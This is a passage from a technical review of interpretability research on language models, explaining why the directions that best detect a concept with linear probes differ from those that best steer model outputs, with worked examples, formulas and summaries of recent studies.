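The tracing is more convincing as an account of what the probes detect. The toxicity score depended heavily on two first-layer features, one that responds to insults about a person's intelligence and another that responds to expletives and slurs. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responds to geographic names, and one of that probe's three training datasets consists of statements about cities.

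*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found a partial overlap between what a probe reads and what drives behaviour. Erasing a truth direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements. The figure was 12.1% for 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output, and 0.7% for random features.

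### Answers that the model doesn't give

A model may contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer wrongly. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight language models on short stories with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In 80 items, the evidence contradicts common sense, as it would in a story where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on items that agree with common sense identified the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

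The models can evidently use this information sometimes. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two lettered options, one with the arrow from cause to effect and one with it reversed, but 26.3% of the time when asked the ordinary yes-or-no question.

Ding and Zhang then intervened on the probed direction in the same model. They paired commonsense questions with their reversals ("Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?") and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed within each pair. Erasing the direction at layer 27 reduced this difference by 96%, while erasing a random direction barely changed it. So the model needed the direction to distinguish the two questions. But moving the activation along it changed yes-or-no accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

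Copying the whole activation from a matching commonsense item worked better, correcting 57.1% of the model's 42 wrong answers. This is limited evidence about causal knowledge, because a whole activation from a late layer can also contain the model's finished answer to the other item.

The gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers may be smaller than the main results suggest. Ding and Zhang warn that their labels partly coincide with the format of the question, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from phrasing. Probes trained on one sentence template averaged only 67.2% accuracy on the others. On a more carefully controlled set of items, Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers and the probe's predictions were all correct.

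*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on another task. When the model picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time. Only the output layer comes after the final layer, so the right answer was often linearly readable just before the model produced the wrong one.

### A direction that controls choices

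Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a probed direction with a very large effect on behaviour. They had Gemma-3-27B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to calculate a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the user's message predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. When they left a topic out of the training data, the correlation on that topic was still about 0.83.

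To steer the model, Gilg and colleagues added the direction at the tokens of the first task and subtracted it at the tokens of the second, in layer 23. As they varied the amount added from −6% to +6% of an average activation's length, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions had no effect. The same direction also worked when a prompt gave the model another persona, such as a mathematician or an evil character, moving the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. Gilg and colleagues chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but that can hardly explain an effect this large.

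Yet when they erased the direction from every token, even at layer 23, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Erasing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model can compute its choice from other directions when this one is missing. If they had tested the direction only by erasing it, it would have looked as irrelevant as depth in the bracket models.

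Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, but the probe was most accurate at layer 32. To find out at which layers the model reads its choice from the end of the user's message, Gilg and colleagues replaced the activation there with the one from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34 and almost never from layer 35 on. Probes could still read the preference well beyond layer 35, after the model had apparently finished using it at that position.

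Steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 in Qwen-3.5-122B, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen than at the layer steered in Gemma (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.87). Much larger multiples raised the change to 0.17 at most. The test used only 10 pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and Gilg and colleagues suspect that this weakens steering at a single layer.

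### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the labels. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on the model's own choices, so it was likely to find something related to choosing. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on facts about the input, which a model might represent for reasons unrelated to the output under test. But the result for Qwen shows that labels based on behaviour aren't enough.

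Even when a variable matters for the task, a model may not depend on the direction a probe finds for it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and decoded many task variables from their activations. Erasing the probed directions affected behaviour about as little as erasing random ones, while interventions on the full state had much larger effects. These networks probably spread the relevant information over more directions than the probe finds, as Gemma seems to do with preferences.

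The choice of intervention may matter most. The preference direction in Gemma was sufficient to change the model's choices but not necessary for them. Ding and Zhang's direction was necessary for distinguishing a question from its reversal, but moving along it didn't change the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested depth only by removing it. A better test would set depth to a different value and check whether the predictions that depend on it change to match, such as whether the sequence can end.

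## Why is the best direction for detecting a property seldom the best for changing it?

Most of the interventions described so far erased or added the direction that a probe had learned. But training selects that direction for how well it separates labelled examples, regardless of its effect when added to an activation. If the numbers in an activation are correlated, as they are in real language models, the direction that best separates two classes usually isn't the direction in which they differ on average.

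### Subtracting the noise

Let $\delta$ be the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary together among examples that share a label. A probe with direction $w$ puts the average scores of the two classes $w \cdot \delta$ apart, and the scores within each class have variance $w^\top \Sigma_W w$. The probe separates the classes well if the gap is large relative to the spread, so we want the $w$ that maximises

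$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W w}$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma_W w \propto \delta$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$$

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

Suppose that activations consist of two numbers. Positive examples average (0.5, 0) and negative ones (−0.5, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0) and the second number has the same average in both classes. Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then

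$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Scaled to length 1, the discriminant is (0.74, −0.67). It weights the second number almost as heavily as the first, although the second number alone is no help in predicting the label.

The second number is useful because it measures the noise in the first. In both classes, when the second number is 1 above its average, the first tends to be 0.9 above its own. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first removes most of the noise, cutting the variance from 1 to 0.19, and leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. For example, a negative example at (0.7, 1.2) scores 0.7 along the mean difference, which looks positive. After the subtraction, it scores 0.7 − 1.08 = −0.38, which is correctly negative.

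For normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $d'$ is 1 for the mean difference and $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$ for the discriminant, so their AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.95.

The same weights are a problem for steering. To move an average negative example across the gap between the classes, we can add the mean difference, which takes it to (0.5, 0), the average positive example. To move the first number equally far with the discriminant, we have to add (1, −0.9), which takes the example to (0.5, −0.9). This changes the second number almost as much as the first, although the classes don't differ in it. The two numbers normally rise and fall together, so the result is an unusual activation, and only about 12% of positive examples lie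 as far from their average. How much harm this does depends on how later layers respond to the second number, which we can't work out from labelled activations.

The discriminant would still appear to steer better than the mean difference if we measured success by the discriminant's own score. A push of length 1 along the discriminant raises that score by 1, while a push of length 1 along the mean difference raises it by only 0.74. In general, a push of a given length raises a probe's score most when it is along the probe's own direction.

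### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem in brain imaging, where researchers often treated a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. If $x$ is the measurements, $s$ the signal and $\varepsilon$ noise, the pattern $a$ and the filter $w$ appear in two different equations:

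$$x = a\,s + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \hat{s} = w \cdot x$$

In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The filter (1, −1) recovers the brain signal perfectly. The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question.

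An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, but the pattern is again (1, 0).

Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data, $\Sigma_h w$, converts it into a pattern. For the Fisher discriminant, this pattern points in the direction of the mean difference. In the example of the two numbers, with equally many positives and negatives, the gap between the classes raises the first number's variance from 1 to 1.25 when the covariance is computed over all examples. Multiplying this covariance by the filter (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), which is in the direction of the mean difference. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. For instance, *Spatiotemporal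 Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because a decoder may put weight on a brain source only to cancel correlated noise.

So detection needs a filter, and a pattern is the more natural choice for steering. LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, uses both. It measures how much to remove with a filter and removes that amount along the mean difference, which is a pattern.

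The smallest push that raises the discriminant's score by a fixed amount depends on how we measure size. If we measure it by length, the smallest push is along the discriminant itself. If we measure it by how unusual the push is given the variation within each class, $v^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} v$, the smallest push is along the mean difference.

However, a pattern shows only where a signal appears, and a surgeon would also need to know whether the function depends on the tissue there. The mean difference also includes any accidental difference between the positive and negative examples. The argument is a reason to try the mean difference before the discriminant when steering, but it doesn't guarantee that the mean difference will work.

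### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two. They couldn't use the Fisher discriminant itself, because the activations had several thousand dimensions and they had fewer examples than that, so the estimated covariance had no inverse. They added a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal instead:

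$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the covariance less influence, and the direction approaches the mean difference. They expressed $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-number example $\tau$ is 1, and the directions are as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC | Change in the second number per unit of change in the first |
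|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.74, −0.67) | 0.95 | −0.90 |
| $\tau$ | (0.91, −0.41) | 0.87 | −0.45 |
| $10\tau$ | (1.00, −0.08) | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0 |

Sadeghi and Becker tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their main experiments used a layer a little before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured how much steering favoured words such as "great" over words such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

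To hold side effects equal, Sadeghi and Becker also ran each intervention on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences and measured how much it changed the next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They then compared all directions at strengths that produced the same small change.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the last two columns, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best steering direction on half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half.

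| Concept | Model | $\lambda = \tau$, original texts | $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
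| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, the results for truthfulness fit the argument about filters and patterns. The best direction for detection steered weakly, and no direction clearly steered better than the mean difference. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference.

Most of that sentiment gain seems to have come from a mismatch between texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. Matching the texts also left the probe with less of each review, so the mismatch may not fully explain the gain.

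The mean difference doesn't always steer better than the probe. In the matched results for truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect when the prompt no longer included an instruction to answer carefully. Even so, steering was strongest at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$, and detection was best at $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$. In every case, the best steering direction lies closer to the mean difference than the best detector does.

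Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with the original texts. The best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best detection directions in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference had no steering effect. In four of the 59, the range of directions statistically tied for best at steering overlapped with the range tied for best at detection. The 60 combinations amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests, because they involve only three models and two concepts, and nearby layers have similar activations. The ordering also held when they rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four cases where rotation could produce the same side effect.

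A simple model in which only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour explains much of this. In this model, the steering effect is proportional to the push's strength times the cosine of its angle with the mean difference. At $\lambda = \tau$ the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen, the model predicts 0.33 of the mean difference's effect at $\tau$ and 0.79 at $10\tau$, and the measured values were 0.25 and 0.80.

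The prediction was too low for Gemma. For truthfulness at $10\tau$, it was 0.53, while the measured value was 1.07. According to Sadeghi and Becker, a large part of Gemma's mean difference neither detects the concept nor steers the model. This is consistent with the mean difference's AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness, which corresponds to class averages only about a third of a standard deviation apart. Adding the mean difference still made true answers more likely, so a direction can steer a model even when it is nearly useless as a probe.

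The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model could produce a correct answer to a factual question. Among questions that Qwen had been getting wrong without much consistency, steering it towards "unknown" along the probe's direction raised the share it declined to answer by 28 percentage points, and steering along the mean difference raised it by 30. In Gemma, both directions raised the share by 18 points. In LLaMA, the probe's direction raised it by 32 points and the mean difference by 44.

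Sadeghi and Becker calculated all of these directions from a formula rather than by training probes, so their results don't automatically apply to trained probes. Logistic regression would find the Fisher discriminant if it had unlimited data and the classes were normally distributed with equal covariance. But if there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are perfectly separable, a logistic probe with little regularisation instead approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin between the closest examples of the two classes.

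### Trained probes on 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, did test trained probes. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For every concept, they trained each method on 144 examples written by language models, then tested how well it detected the concept in new text. For steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings.

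| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the trained probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. With sparse autoencoders, choosing the feature that best detects each concept, instead of the one whose description matches it, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

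Still, 0.239 out of 2 is a poor score, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better. Wu and colleagues also chose the best strength for each method and concept instead of comparing methods at the same level of side effects, although the ratings for fluency and following the instruction are lower when steering disrupts the output.

ReFT-r1, their own method, trains one direction for both tasks at once. It detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered much better than the mean difference, so a single direction can be good at both. Likewise, the preference probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-27B's choices steered those choices almost completely. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest only that another direction might have done the same with fewer side effects.

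### Would a better probe close the gap?

One might object that poor estimation causes the gap. Inverting a covariance matrix with thousands of dimensions amplifies errors in its estimate, so perhaps a better-regularised probe would detect and steer equally well.

Someone who needs one direction for both detecting a property and changing it can often find a good compromise. For truthfulness in LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker found that moving from $\tau$ to $10\tau$ raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of the mean difference's effect, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.01. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the detector at $10\tau$ was statistically tied with the best one at the layer used in the main experiments.

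But this regularisation improves steering by making the probe more like the mean difference. A better estimate of the covariance should have the opposite effect, because the more accurately we know the noise, the more of it a probe can subtract, and the further its direction moves from the mean difference. The gap is widest in the two-number example, where the covariance is known exactly.

Whitening multiplies every activation by $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}$, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class and have equal variance. The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference are then the same vector, (1.94, −1.22) in the example, so one direction seems to be best for both detecting the property and changing it.

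The whitened vector (1.94, −1.22) corresponds to two different directions in the model's own coordinates, depending on whether we use it as a displacement or as a probe. To convert it as a displacement, we undo the whitening by multiplying it by $\Sigma_W^{1/2}$, which gives (1, 0). To convert it as a probe that gives the original activations the same scores, we multiply it by $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}$, which gives (5.26, −4.74), a multiple of the discriminant.

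The same distinction matters when moving directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit one linear map from model A's activations to model B's and another from B's to A's. A displacement goes through the A-to-B map. A probe goes through the transpose of the B-to-A map, so that it gives B's activations the scores it would have given A's. Probes moved this way kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, while probes moved into Gemma as displacements kept at most 17%. Mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect when moved as displacements, and the effect was smaller in all twelve pairs when they were moved as probes.

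### The causal inner product

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a general way to relate the two roles, which they called the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal statement of it. A language model computes the probability of the next token $y$ from the dot product of its final activation $h$ and a learned vector $u_y$ for that token:

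$$\Pr(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot u_y)$$

A concept can therefore appear as two kinds of direction. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" works as a probe, because its dot product with $h$ equals the log of the odds that the model gives "queen" over "king". The other kind is the direction to add to $h$ to make female words more likely. The causal inner product relates them through an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$:

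$$g_y = A(u_y - c) \qquad\qquad \ell = A^{-\top} h$$

Replacing $h$ and $u_y$ with $\ell$ and $g_y$ leaves every next-token probability the same and gives each concept a single direction for both probing and steering. In the original coordinates, a probe direction $p$ corresponds to the steering direction $A^\top A\,p$. This has the same structure as whitening, with $A^\top A$ in place of the covariance.

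The matrix $A$ must make the directions of independent concepts perpendicular. Gender and language, for example, are independent because a word can change in one without changing in the other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as an ideal setting, in which steering one concept would not interfere with others. The theory assumes that such a matrix exists.

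*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits the causal inner product with unifying the geometry of probing and steering. The inner product does this by converting between the two. The theory therefore implies that one should not steer with the probe's direction $p$ unless $A^\top A\,p$ points along $p$.

The same three researchers and Todd Nief later pointed out a limitation of the causal inner product in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park et al., 2026). It concerns differences between the scores $h \cdot u_y$, which can stay the same while probabilities change. For example, steering from male to female might leave the difference between the scores of "king" and "King" unchanged, yet both words become less probable if the scores of other words rise. The paper therefore measures side effects on the probabilities themselves. It calls adding a probe's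 direction to an activation a "type mismatch" because a probe is a function of activations, not a displacement.

Their alternative, dual steering, converts the probe direction $p$ into a displacement $v$ by solving

$$(\mathrm{Cov}[u \mid h] + \alpha I)\,v = \varepsilon\, p$$

The covariance here is that of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the equation solvable when the model is nearly certain of the next token. One takes a small step along $v$, recomputes the covariance and repeats. Without the $\alpha$ term, and in the limit of very small steps, this path reaches any given probe score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original prediction, if a minimum exists.

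In one test, Gemma-3-4B was steered towards third-person verbs as it continued a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding the probe's direction made the unrelated word "to" more likely during the shift from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering moved probability directly between the two verbs. It also preserved unrelated probabilities better for the other concepts tested, both in this model and in one that matches images with text. Plain addition often did reasonably well too when the direction was the mean difference between activations.

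Dual steering and the filter-to-pattern conversion that Haufe and colleagues use both turn a probe into a displacement, but the two displacements can differ. The conversion depends on how activations vary across the data, while dual steering depends on how the model's output responds to a change in the activation. Park and colleagues tested dual steering only on the final activation, where the formula for the next-token probabilities gives that response exactly. Most steering takes place in earlier layers, where the response depends on every later layer.

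## What must be known in advance to make a probe change the output?

To train a probe, one needs activations from a single layer and a label for each text. Neither contains direct information about what the later layers do with an activation, yet a push changes the output only through those layers. This suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Labels describe the input, for example whether a review is favourable.
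2. The effect of a push at one layer depends on how the later layers respond to it.
3. Whether that effect is the intended one depends on which outputs we want to make more likely.
4. So activations and labels alone don't determine a direction that will have the intended effect.

Suppose two models have the same first ten layers but different later ones. Their layer-ten activations are identical for every text, so any training method gives the same probe for both. If only one model's later layers use the probe's direction, moving the activations along it changes that model's output but not the other's. Using the difference between the classes' mean activations instead of a probe has the same problem, and collecting more labels wouldn't help.

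However, this only shows that success isn't guaranteed. Training adjusts all the layers of a model together, so the early layers learn to supply what the later ones use, and a difference between classes is probably more likely to affect the output than a random direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about its behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions across examples, which one can check before steering. Labels can also describe the model's output instead of its input, as in Gilg and colleagues' probe for preferences.

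Conversely, more than one direction can produce the same effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if some direction has no effect on the later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector doesn't change what the vector does, at least for small changes to the activations. The argument is sound, but their experiments support it only weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 led to similar sentiment scores, which they interpret as equivalence. But the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

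### Three factors in the effect of a push

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) turn the second and third steps of the argument into a formula. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to a list of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. They then ask how much a small push $v$ to the activation $h$ changes this probability.

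The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p$. Let $J_h$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to $h$, so that $J_h v$ lists the change in each token's logit. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average weights each token by its probability:

$$\Delta p_y \approx p_y\,\big[(J_h v)_y - \text{average of } J_h v\big]$$

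Let $r_c$ be 1 for tokens on the concept's list and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the listed tokens gives the covariance of $r_c$ and $J_h v$, again weighted by probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

$$\Delta P_c \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

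Capacity measures how much the push changes the output, whichever tokens it affects. Responsiveness measures how easily the listed tokens can gain or lose probability in this context. If their total probability is $P$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, so it is highest at $P = 0.5$ and close to zero when the tokens are very unlikely or nearly certain. Alignment measures whether the push favours the listed tokens over the others.

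As an invented example, take a model with only three possible next tokens and a list that contains only "cannot":

| Token | Probability $p$ | On the list $r_c$ | Change in logit $J_h v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 0.2 | 1 | +1 |
| will | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| may | 0.3 | 0 | +1 |

The changes in logit average zero, and their standard deviation, the capacity, is 1. Responsiveness is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}$ = 0.4. Alignment is only 0.5, because the push raises the logit of "may" as much as that of "cannot". The product of the three is 0.2, so a push one tenth as long raises the probability of "cannot" by about 0.02, from 0.20 to 0.22.

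If the push raised only the logit of "may", alignment would be −0.33 and "cannot" would become less likely even though its own logit hadn't changed. If "cannot" started with a probability of 0.0001, responsiveness would be 0.01, and a push with the same capacity and alignment would have one fortieth of the effect.

### The factors in four models

Shafran and Geva measured the factors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, GPT-4.1 mini completed 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", with a sentence that clearly expressed the concept. It also completed each opening once in an ordinary way. The concept's list contained every token that appeared in the training set's completions expressing the concept but in none of the ordinary ones.

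These lists must be noisy, because the training set had only 243 ordinary sentences. A common word could easily be missing from those sentences by chance and end up on the list for an unrelated concept.

To calculate capacity, Shafran and Geva use the matrix

$$G_h = J_h^\top (\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top)\, J_h$$

The capacity of a push $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top G_h v}$. At the final layer, $G_h$ is the covariance matrix that Park and colleagues use for dual steering, and *FishBack* (2026) uses the same matrix to extend their method to earlier layers. Shafran and Geva found that capacity was a good predictor of how much random pushes of various strengths would change the output.

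The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G_h$ show how many directions the output is sensitive to. Shafran and Geva summarize them as an effective number of directions, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which equals $k$ if $k$ directions matter equally and the rest don't matter. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

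Most directions therefore have very little effect, and directions learned from labels are only moderately better than random ones. Probe directions had 38% more capacity than random directions, and mean differences had 90% more. As a rough illustration, suppose that 30 out of 4,000 directions matter equally and the rest don't matter at all. A random direction would then have about 9% of the highest possible capacity, and one with 90% more would have only about 16%.

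To measure responsiveness, they looked at which tokens gained probability when they steered. As long as the text remained reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions gave much the same result, so the context seems to impose this limit. The limit is loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is about 3,200 tokens.

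Alignment varied most with context. Given the token list, one can calculate the direction that most efficiently promotes the concept in a particular context:

$$v^* \propto (G_h + \lambda I)^{-1} J_h^\top (\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top)\, r_c$$

In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in most of the models. When a direction calculated in one context was used in another, it had at most about 40% of the alignment of the best direction there. So no single direction for "trust" or "refusal" can be close to the best one in every context.

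The effect of a push also depends on its position in the text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva applied a mean difference for "green" at each position and calculated its effect on the probability that the next word is "green". Capacity was highest at the final position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions before the answer. The push had 3.2 times as much effect at "green" as at the final position.

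The study measured how much capacity, responsiveness and alignment matter in ordinary text by steering with mean differences in 16,000 passages from web pages. The gain in the concept's probability was 84% smaller in the bottom quarter of cases for capacity than in the top quarter, and 95% smaller for responsiveness. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

These results were almost guaranteed to come out this way, because the effect of a small push equals the product of the three factors, and a negative alignment makes the product negative. The experiment still provides evidence about real text, where the factors evidently vary enough for the same direction to work well in one passage and have the opposite of the intended effect in another.

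The formula also helps decide where to steer. Shafran and Geva tried steering at only a quarter of the positions, either those with the highest predicted effect or the same number chosen at random. Averaged over layers and concepts, choosing by predicted effect rather than at random raised the steering score, which combines concept expression with fluency, from 0.15 to 0.27 in Gemma and from 0.25 to 0.40 in Mistral. The gains in Qwen and Llama were smaller. Choosing positions this way uses all three factors, and therefore the token list.

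### Probes confined to directions that matter

Shafran and Geva then trained what they call causal probes. They averaged $G_h$ over the training texts for a concept, took the directions with the highest average capacity (up to 128), and trained a logistic probe that could use only those directions. Compared with ordinary probes, the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, which raises the error rate by about half, though they describe the loss as small.

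This training used no list of target tokens. The matrix $G_h$ depends on the model's derivatives and next-token probabilities, not on $r_c$. Only responsiveness and alignment require the list. So the third step of the argument doesn't imply that one has to specify the target outputs before training a direction. In this experiment, training with labels and information about the later layers gave better steering than training with the same labels alone.

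Shafran and Geva still used the target concept to choose the steering strength. They tried 14 strengths for each method and kept the one that scored best on other openings, as graded by a language model that knew the concept. This choice uses far less information than a full list of tokens, but it requires knowing which outputs are wanted.

The labels also contained more information about outputs than was assumed in the first step. The positive examples were sentences that express the concept, which is what steering was supposed to make the model write. The probe learned from activations at the positions where the model was predicting the words of those sentences. For a concept like geographic locations, describing the input is almost the same task as specifying the desired output. The two tasks differ in Palit and colleagues' harassment report, where the text is toxic but the next word shouldn't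 be.

Causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which requires no derivatives. Ordinary probes also steer weakly because of how they subtract noise, and a probe confined to 128 directions has less freedom to do this, so part of the improvement might be unrelated to capacity. A good test would be to confine probes to 128 directions chosen another way, such as those along which activations vary most. Shafran and Geva compared causal probes with ordinary probes, mean differences and ReFT-r1, but not with such a control.

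### Training on the output

Other methods use information about the output directly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, for example that it stores the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and uses it to choose the verb. The method then looks for one or more directions that play this role. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where".

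The search requires pairs of inputs, along with the output that each swap should produce. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes generating these outputs by stopping the hypothesised procedure partway through, changing one variable's value, then letting the procedure continue and recording its answer.

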